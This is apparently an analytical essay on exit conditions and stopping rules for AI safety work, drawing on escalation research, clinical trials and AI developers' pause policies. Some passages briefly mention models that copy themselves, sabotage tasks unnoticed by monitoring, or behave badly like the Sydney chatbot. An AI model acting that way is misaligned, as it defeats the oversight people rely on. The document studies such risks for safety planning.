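Explanations of escalation often start with personal responsibility. In a 1976 experiment, Staw found that people put more money into a failing choice if they had made it themselves. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists one replication with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), 365 participants showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising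 projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original result.

Simonson and Staw's finding about accountability is also doubtful. Two later experiments followed their procedure as closely as possible, and neither found any effect, even though the second used a stronger form of accountability and more participants. So the coalition should not expect people to stop just because someone will review how they decided.

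Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest that the main problem is hope. Their participants, about two thirds of them business students and the rest mid-level managers, read about a company considering whether to spend $2.5 million launching an improved truck valve. Some participants decided whether to launch it and became responsible for the product. The others gave their opinion anonymously, left the decision to a boss, and, in the story, spent the next two years on a different project.

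Everyone then learned that the valve's market share was far below expectations because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The company would make more money by selling the equipment. Even so, 68 of the 130 participants in the analysis chose to continue.

Participants who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but this effect was no longer significant (p = 0.12) once the researchers controlled for how promising each person thought the valve was after the bad news. People who had begun with high hopes took a rosier view of the disappointing sales. When one part of the business did worse than they had expected, they also tended to decide that it mattered less to the valve's success, although nothing they had read suggested this.

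The coalition could do the same with its poll. If the gap between the parties grew by 10 points, its members might decide that elite opinion had mattered more than voters' opinions all along. A written threshold makes this harder, because the coalition has already said how much the gap matters.

In a 2002 study of commercial lending, changing the person in charge of a loan reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Dunegan found conditional support in a working organisation for giving the first and later decisions to different people. If hope is the main problem, the new person should not share it, so a retired legislator who had cheered the campaign on from the start would be a poor choice, even without a formal role in it.

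Better information may help more than the executives' results suggest. Pala and colleagues asked 168 students to imagine that they were supermarket directors who had supported a discount strategy, then told them that it was going badly. The students could invest up to €1 million more. Those with no help invested about €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors in the business and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affect one another. Only the diagram group invested significantly less than the group with no help, and the difference between the diagram and list groups was not statistically significant.

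A dark logic model is also a diagram of causes, so the coalition could reread its own model before deciding whether to stop. But even the students who had a diagram put a lot more money into a failing strategy.

### Stage gates

Many companies build stopping points into product development. At each "stage gate", managers compare a project with preset targets and decide whether to fund the next stage. In theory, this ends weak projects before the company has spent much on them.

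In practice, many weak projects get through. Nickel and colleagues cite estimates that 40 to more than 80 percent of projects in some industries fall short of their goals. Not all of those were mistakes, because a company may reasonably back several failures to get one large success. But Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, point out that managers' reluctance to end a failing project gets more expensive as the product approaches its launch. They suspected that managers are more reluctant when the product is highly innovative, because of the excitement it creates, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that the results supported this. AI safety projects are often new and exciting to the people who run them, so they may be especially hard to stop.

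Managers can also forget what the project was for. A 2000 study of information technology projects found that the best explanation for escalation was a "completion effect", in which finishing the project replaces making money as the goal. A coalition that has spent two years on a licensing bill might come to care more about passing it than about whether it would still make anyone safer.

An ordinary stage gate tests only whether the project is on target, so it would not catch this. Suppose the targets are to find a sponsor by March, get a committee hearing by June and win a vote by September. The coalition could meet all three by letting legislators remove one safeguard after another. Each gate therefore needs a second test, such as whether an outside lawyer still thinks the bill is better than no bill.

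### Experts and a disappointing pilot

An experiment with 280 academics, graduate students and research staff gives some reason to doubt that the coalition's most experienced members would be the best at interpreting a pilot. The participants predicted the results of a programme in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, in which politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents and sometimes asked a question to be answered by pressing a key. The organisers had already piloted the programme with one politician and 1,200 households. That pilot made no significant difference to what people thought of the politician or the government, and neither did the full programme.

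The forecasters were too optimistic. Their average predictions were often more than five times the actual effects, and hearing beforehand that a pilot had taken place did not change their predictions.

The researchers also asked forecasters to predict what share of the people who picked up the phone would answer the politician's question. Some forecasters, chosen at random, saw the pilot's disappointing results first. Seeing the results lowered the average forecast by 16 percentage points among forecasters who said they knew little about this area of research, but the difference was only 0.4 points among those who said they knew it well, which could easily be due to chance.

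The experts may have had a good reason for this. The pilot's results concerned people's opinions, not how many of them answered the question, and the experts may have assumed that nobody would expand a failed programme without fixing it first. The researchers also relied on people to describe their own expertise. But the full programme failed too, so the experts' confidence was misplaced in this case.

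The coalition could reduce the problem by asking each member to write down, before the pilot, what they would conclude from a good, a bad and a neutral result. A neutral result suggests that the campaign will achieve less than the coalition hoped, though it isn't a sign of harm. If the gain falls from 10 points to 5 and nothing else changes, launching at once is worth −1.

### The trust that persistence earns

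People may also persist because of what others will think of them. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which found that many separate factors contribute to escalation. The meta-analysis concluded that researchers had focused on the features of projects and individual psychology, and had neglected social and structural causes.

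Dorison and colleagues therefore recruited 3,888 Americans for three experiments. In the first, participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive as more honest and more caring for finishing the product than for abandoning it. Their ratings of the executive's ability differed less, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

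In the second experiment, participants could send part of a small bonus to a stranger who had supposedly made the same choice. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger could return part of it, so sending money was a sign of trust. Participants sent an average of 60 percent of the bonus to strangers who had persisted and 47 percent to those who had stopped.

The trust was partly justified. In the third experiment, participants made the product decision themselves, and those who persisted returned 35 percent of the money, compared with 31 percent for those who stopped. But participants were no more likely to persist when they knew somebody was watching. Dorison and colleagues suggest that participants may have already absorbed how others judge people who give up. The result could also mean that reputation is not an important cause of escalation, at least in a one-off decision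 with a stranger.

A coalition leader who obeys an exit condition may therefore lose the trust of donors and allies, even if the decision is sound. Announcing the condition in advance might reduce that risk. As ESCP points out, a leader who has publicly promised to stop at a certain loss is less likely to be accused of inconsistency for stopping. Dorison and colleagues did not test such promises, but they think people trust those whose actions match their words, which supports the idea.

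Leaders can also praise people for stopping a project. A former head of Eastman Kodak counted a product team as a success if it rightly abandoned its idea, and called one such project "the world's fastest failure".

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has the strongest working model of an exit condition. In many large trials, an independent board of doctors and statisticians examines the results at scheduled times. The researchers running the trial do not see these results and often do not know which patients are taking the drug. The trial's plan states beforehand how large a difference between the groups should lead the board to recommend stopping. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but if it ignored a warning of harm, it would have to justify itself to regulators and ethics committees.

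The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why exit conditions matter. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats, and doctors were already prescribing them in the hope of saving lives. The trial began in 1987 and enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. In April 1989, after a warning from its safety monitoring board, the trial stopped giving patients either drug. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

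The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors intended, but had also more than doubled the death rate. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have looked like a success. The coalition would make the same mistake if it based its exit condition on support for licensing and ignored what was happening to the bill.

Boards also have to avoid stopping too readily. Statisticians often treat a difference as significant if there is less than a 5 percent chance that it would arise when the treatment has no effect. But each time a board applies this test to the accumulating data, it risks another false alarm. With five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent.

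One common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires very strong evidence early and less later. With five looks at the data, the difference between the groups must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. Boards often accept weaker evidence when the difference suggests harm, because waiting for certainty could lead to more deaths.

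A British leukaemia trial called AML12 nearly stopped early because of a misleading result. It compared four courses of chemotherapy with five, and early results strongly favoured five. The board overseeing the trial thought the benefit was too large to be plausible and let the trial continue, and the difference later disappeared. If the board had stopped the trial, doctors might have given many more patients an extra course of toxic treatment with no benefit.

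If the coalition stops by mistake, it gives up a good campaign. With the pilot described earlier, it loses an average of 1.4 points (14 percent of 10) to false alarms, slightly more than the 1.35 points it loses to harmful campaigns that the pilot misses. A more sensitive alarm could easily make matters worse. If the coalition lowered its threshold so that the pilot flagged 90 percent of harmful campaigns but also half of the good ones, the value of piloting first would fall from 3.25 to 2.05, and launching at once would be better.

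Stopping a project by mistake can also affect the next decision. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, some of whom had earlier abandoned a project that turned out to be promising. That experience made them expect to regret stopping again, and those who focus strongly on potential gains became more likely to continue with a failing project. Managers who had earlier persisted with a failure tended to expect to regret continuing, which made some of them more willing to stop.

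The board would be easier for the coalition to copy than the measurements. The coalition could ask three outsiders to control the money for the next stage, and send them the poll results before the campaign's staff see them. The people with the highest hopes for the campaign would then no longer decide whether to fund the next stage. AI companies' safety policies do not always take such decisions away from the most hopeful people.

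But the board in the heart trial could compare deaths in two large groups that differed only by chance. The coalition would be comparing one state with another, and a local scandal could widen the gap between the parties by 8 points even if the adverts had no effect. Even if the coalition randomly chose which towns see the adverts, it would still have only one legislature to observe.

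## Exit conditions in the practice of AI developers and funders

AI developers have published several promises to stop or slow down if their work becomes too dangerous. Few of these promises have all five parts of a usable exit condition: an observable, a threshold, a date, a person who decides and a prepared way out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each specifying the safeguards needed for models of a given ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

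Anthropic would therefore pause only if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the safeguards for that level were finished. This condition worked as a deadline for the safeguards, which Anthropic met in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, counts those safeguards as a success and also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

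But the requirements changed as the models improved. The table is based on Anthropic's published revision log (2026) and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive without human help prompts more tests, where it once triggered stronger safeguards automatically | The ability is less dangerous at that level than the company had assumed |
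| October 2024 | A written argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Full testing is due every six months instead of every three | Teams were rushing their tests |
| May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | It was a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer commits to pausing regardless of what rivals do | A lone pause could make the world less safe |

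Each explanation is plausible, but the May 2025 change relaxed a standard eight days before Anthropic had to meet it. If the sponsor of a clinical trial loosened a stopping rule a week before the safety board met, regulators would ask why. The switch from fixed tests to written arguments also made it easier to explain away a bad result, as participants in the truck valve experiment did.

Anthropic has admitted to some lapses under the first version. One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in both cases.

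### When a pause might backfire

Two weeks before it dropped the commitment, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic then argued that obeying an exit condition could backfire. It said that if one careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

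Karnofsky had made the same argument to Wiblin in July 2025. He said that if Anthropic withdrew from the race, its rivals would think "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit. In his view, AI progress would slow a little, but the overall result would be bad. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that this meant he could not be neutral.

The argument depends on whether rivals would follow. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lone pause removes 2 points of risk from Anthropic's own models but adds 3 because a less careful company takes the lead. If rivals paused too, the risk would fall by 8 points. If the chance that they follow is r, the expected reduction in risk is 8r − (1 − r) points, which is positive when r is above about 11 percent. In this example, a pause could be worthwhile even if rivals would probably carry on.

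Anthropic's broader strategy assumes that rivals do copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers, and he calls these effects very strong. The two positions are compatible if rivals copy only the less demanding practices, since a pause is about as demanding as a practice can be. But in that case, Anthropic cannot rely on the strategy to spread the most demanding measures.

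Critics were more troubled by the broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a concession that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if it had to do so alone. One participant replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company changed requirements "when inconvenient" and now relies on arguments that merely seem reasonable to the company itself. Even if Anthropic is right about pausing alone, outsiders now have less reason to believe its next commitment.

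Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation covers a close race in which one company is careless, which Anthropic thinks is likely enough to plan for.

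Anthropic's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer", also an employee, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. An April 2026 update let the trust request outside reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This makes the evidence more independent, but the reviewers cannot block the company's decisions.

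The new policy is more precise about goals than about conditions for stopping. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal in February to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October. The goal had an observable, a threshold and a date, but missing it would not have obliged the company to stop anything.

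### Crossing a threshold without stopping

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and the company based its decision on expectations. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

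Counting expectations is sensible because feedback is slow. By the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

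No one can measure the acceleration precisely enough to apply a rule that requires action at a factor of 2.00 but not at 1.97. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

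Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under the policy, the company instead plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, attempt ambitious security research, and submit its risk reports to outside review. These measures may reduce the risk while development continues.

Later that month, Anthropic slowed down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic's staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though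 that number does not show how many were serious.

A company can therefore delay its work even when no rule forces it to. But Anthropic has not said what result in January would count as enough progress, and the people who will judge that progress also answer to shareholders.

### OpenAI's clauses about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" capability need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

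Under OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical capability is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Three months at that speed would bring 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI had to halt. The framework reduces this problem by including an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. Even so, OpenAI's speed threshold is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's is twofold.

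The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The announcement is valuable because it stops the company from weakening its safeguards quietly. But staying more protective than the rival is a low standard if the rival has almost no protection, so the least careful developer could end up setting OpenAI's standard.

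In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's "stop and assist" clause has a threshold and a rough date, but there is no agreed way to tell when the threshold has been met, since nobody can measure a rival's chance of success or whether its values are close enough. The clause also doesn't specify who decides, and it leaves the form of the assistance to case-by-case agreements. Each company has reason to think its rivals are less careful than itself, so OpenAI could always conclude that the clause does not apply.

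OpenAI has also stopped work without invoking the charter. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company disclosed a pause in September in training its most capable models. Its leaders have since called for limits on AI capability that rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but proposed no enforcement.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

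Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. Respondents to a Cornell University survey rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

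The staged release gave OpenAI information it would not have had if it had released everything in February. It was less useful for halting or reversing the release, because OpenAI had not said beforehand how much misuse would stop the next stage and could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University also released their own copy of the full model, after which holding back the original would have prevented little.

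The lack of detected misuse is also weak evidence that the plan was safe. People who misuse a model try to hide it, and if a small model is useless to propagandists, releasing it shows little about how they would use a larger one. OpenAI completed every stage, so the case shows that a developer can release a model gradually, but not that OpenAI would have stopped if the results had been bad.

### Renewals and exit grants

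Funders can commit in stages more simply, because a grant ends unless someone renews it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research on AI alignment. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, citing among its reasons a very positive review of one of the institute's results by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding.

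The renewal followed new evidence of the research's quality. A funder worried about backfire would also need to ask whether the research had made AI more dangerous, for example by helping companies build more capable systems. A review that favoured the research on quality could count against it on this question.

Some funders also make exit grants, final payments that give an organisation time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. These grants make it easier for a funder to stop its support, because staff don't lose their jobs immediately. If a project is doing harm, though, the grant should pay for winding it down, because continuing normal work would do more damage.

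### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November essay proposes a law to slow "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models, which then do the same. Häggström (2026) quotes the main passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to make future ones more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

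Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. According to Parekh, Amodei describes it as an experiment, and staff can use the new model for safety and security work in the meantime.

The passage specifies no observation that would end or extend the wait. The wait ends when the time runs out, unless the agency decides otherwise. An exit condition could turn this delay into a decision, as the table shows with invented additions to the passage.

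| Part | Amodei's proposal | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A model with significantly greater capabilities | Results from outside evaluators who test the model during the wait |
| Threshold | Left to the agency | The model sabotages a task without the company's monitoring noticing, or testers manage to steal a copy |
| Date | 60 to 90 days after training | A decision one week before the wait ends |
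| Person who decides | A qualified agency | The same agency, with published reasons |
| Way out | Research continues with older models | The wait continues until the company fixes the problem and passes a new test |

Other parts of the essay could supply some of these additions. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, and wants the law to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

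Without such additions, the wait may achieve little. In Gould and Bostock's model of how quickly AI might improve itself (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026), a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could buy an extra year or two. Häggström estimated a delay of 84 days for Anthropic's version, assuming six more generations of AI models before humans lose control and no progress during the waits.

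A few months could still be valuable if evaluators used them to find a dangerous flaw. But the rule could also backfire, because the wait applies to each new model and a company can wait less by making fewer, larger jumps. At 60 days each, six small improvements would require 360 days of waiting, while two large ones would require 120. Evaluators would then see fewer intermediate models, and each new one would be more of a surprise. A law could prevent this by making the wait longer for larger jumps.

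Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60-day wait unless its rivals do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is also an exit condition, but it specifies nothing to observe except Anthropic's own belief.

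### Who gets to use the option

In the interview that *Quotes* excerpts, Karnofsky said that giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power later or what they will want. By this reasoning, giving an agency the power to lengthen the wait is not necessarily a cautious choice, even though the agency does not have to use it.

The value of an option to lengthen the wait depends on who holds it. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. A longer wait gains 10 points if the model is dangerous and loses 6 if it is safe, because a careful developer then loses ground to a careless one. Someone who shared the planners' goals and could tell the two kinds apart would delay only the dangerous models, gaining 5 points on average. An agency that delayed half of each kind would gain 1 point. If lobbyists had captured the agency and it delayed only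 the safe models, it would lose 3 points.

The best reply is that refusing to give the agency this power leaves the decision with companies, whose leaders have money and status at stake. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He told Wiblin that the risk from AI can't be reduced to a low level unless government policy plays an important role. Planners therefore have to compare how the agency would probably make the decision with how the companies would.

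They can also write the law to make the agency more likely to use its power well. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. If the law let the agency lengthen a wait only after specific test results, and the agency then delayed 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones, the option would be worth 3.4 points. But a list of test results would miss unforeseen dangers, and a later legislature could remove the limits while keeping the agency.

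## Past AI safety decisions as a test of the methods

AI developers' exit conditions are only a few years old, so they provide little evidence about whether such rules prevent harm over a decade. Some older decisions have a longer record. People made them to reduce the danger from AI, but many observers now suspect that they increased it. Planners can check whether any of the five methods would have caught the problem in each case, much as traders "back-test" a rule by applying it to past prices.

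### Rules for a fair back-test

Anyone who runs a back-test already knows what happened, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the first direct experiments on it. In one, students read about Britain's 1814 campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Some students weren't told how it ended. The rest were split into groups, and each group read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as true, so most of these groups read a false one.

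Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed Britain had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

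The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed Britain had won considered this more relevant than did those who believed the Gurkas had won. In a second experiment, students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

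FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat this research. One from 2021, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The bias may therefore not appear every time, but guarding against it takes little effort.

In a back-test, hindsight bias makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the missed warnings before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Five rules reduce the problem:

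- Count an objection only if it appears in a dated text from before the outcome. Memories of old conversations do not count.
- Record whether the objection also came before the decision, because a later one could only have helped planners change course.
- Require the objection to describe the way the harm is supposed to have happened. General unease is not enough.
- State whether people still dispute that the decision backfired.
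- Look for warnings that did not come true as well as for those that did.

### The founding of OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not avoid developing AI. Altman thought that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research group that would share its work with everyone. Altman argued that many AI systems, controlled by many people, would keep an occasional bad actor in check.

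Within days, Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. If Dr. Good publishes the basic principles, Dr. Amoral can download them and finish first. This would matter most in a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks, leaving no time to correct mistakes. If AI improved slowly and were easy to control, openness would be more useful because it would keep one company from gaining too much power. Alexander thought this benefit didn't justify the risk. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a post from the same month, compared the plan to publishing instructions for a nuclear bomb.

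The founders read Alexander's objection. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a court exhibit from January 2016 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Musk the post and warned that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but the argument did not depend on who sent it. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, summarised the argument accurately for Musk and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right way to attract recruits for the time being. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had accepted the plan to share less.

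People who now regret the founding of OpenAI usually do so for a different reason. They think it gave Google a serious competitor, which made both companies hurry. Near its end, the Slate Star Codex post describes teams rushing forward and abandoning caution, but Alexander thought this race was already under way and that OpenAI was a desperate response to it, so he wasn't predicting that OpenAI would cause it.

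A clearer warning came in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, under which Holden Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety. Shortly afterwards, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that DeepMind's comfortable lead had given it time to check its work, and that a close competitor would take that time away. The post appeared more than five years before ChatGPT, but over a year after OpenAI was founded and too late to affect the grant.

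A search for sincere objectors before the grant would probably have found some. The post's author had discussed OpenAI with many people who worked on AI risk, and none would defend its original plan as their own opinion. Two of the funder's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were less likely to object. The funder disclosed that both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

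The founders could also have found the danger with a pre-mortem that asked how success might do harm: "OpenAI has become a serious rival to Google, and the world is less safe. Why?" An arms race is an obvious answer. But Altman already believed that AI was coming whatever anyone did, and someone who believes this can dismiss almost any warning about speeding it up.

It is also unclear, and still disputed, whether founding OpenAI backfired, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Google might have worked more slowly and carefully, or it might have moved almost as fast and faced no strong outside competitor.

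### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train it to give answers people prefer. Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 and hoped it would be a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Developers then used it to make chatbots more useful. Critics say this helped make ChatGPT a success in late 2022, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

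*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) described much of this route two years before ChatGPT. Critch rated research on learning human preferences, which includes RLHF, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction. Critch argued that progress in alignment "hastens the pace at which high-powered AI systems will be rolled out", which leaves less time to negotiate treaties. This objection was made before the outcome, so it passes that test. But the research had begun three years before the post, so the objection could only have persuaded people to stop.

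Another critic recalled in 2023 that they had spent two years telling colleagues that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. The critic thought some of these warnings might survive in old online comments. The rules exclude this warning unless somebody finds those comments.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work, arguing that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study harder problems, that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that slowing AI now could cause a more sudden jump later. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

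The critic thought that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but the two then found that they had assumed different totals for investment in AI. The critic's total was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2 to 5 percent, a share Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

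Christiano and the critic still disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought that a model trained on examples of good conversations would have been about as popular. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved badly in early 2023 and, the critic believed, had not been trained with RLHF. Others in the discussion blamed Sydney's behavior on poor training data.

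A dark logic model would probably have included this route, because it has only a few steps: the technique works, chatbots become more useful, companies invest more, and powerful AI arrives sooner. But hearing the objections in 2017 would probably not have stopped the work, since Christiano had heard them by 2023 and still stood by it. An explicit estimate of the size of each step would have been more useful than another objection, because the two sides mostly disagree about those sizes.

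Christiano did find one argument against the work's importance fairly convincing: most of the follow-up research needed much larger models than OpenAI had at the time, so researchers could have waited. If that is right, some of the early effort was wasted rather than harmful.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. The board was responsible for holding the company to its mission of developing AI safely, so the dismissal counts as a safety decision although no particular danger prompted it. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report testimony from a trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, cited a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever,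 also on the board, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest.

When Altman returned, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The dismissal failed to remove Altman, and it probably also backfired on the narrower goal of stronger oversight, because the board lost two of the people most willing to challenge him. The effect on AI safety as a whole is harder to judge, because Altman might have weakened the board anyway and the crisis drew public attention to how OpenAI was run. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, by then worth $852 billion, won the trial in May 2026.

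Ortutay and O'Brien do not mention anyone warning before the dismissal that it would backfire on the board. This is weak evidence that nobody foresaw it, because the board planned in secret. Outsiders did not know of a plan they could object to, and any doubts board members had may not have been recorded.

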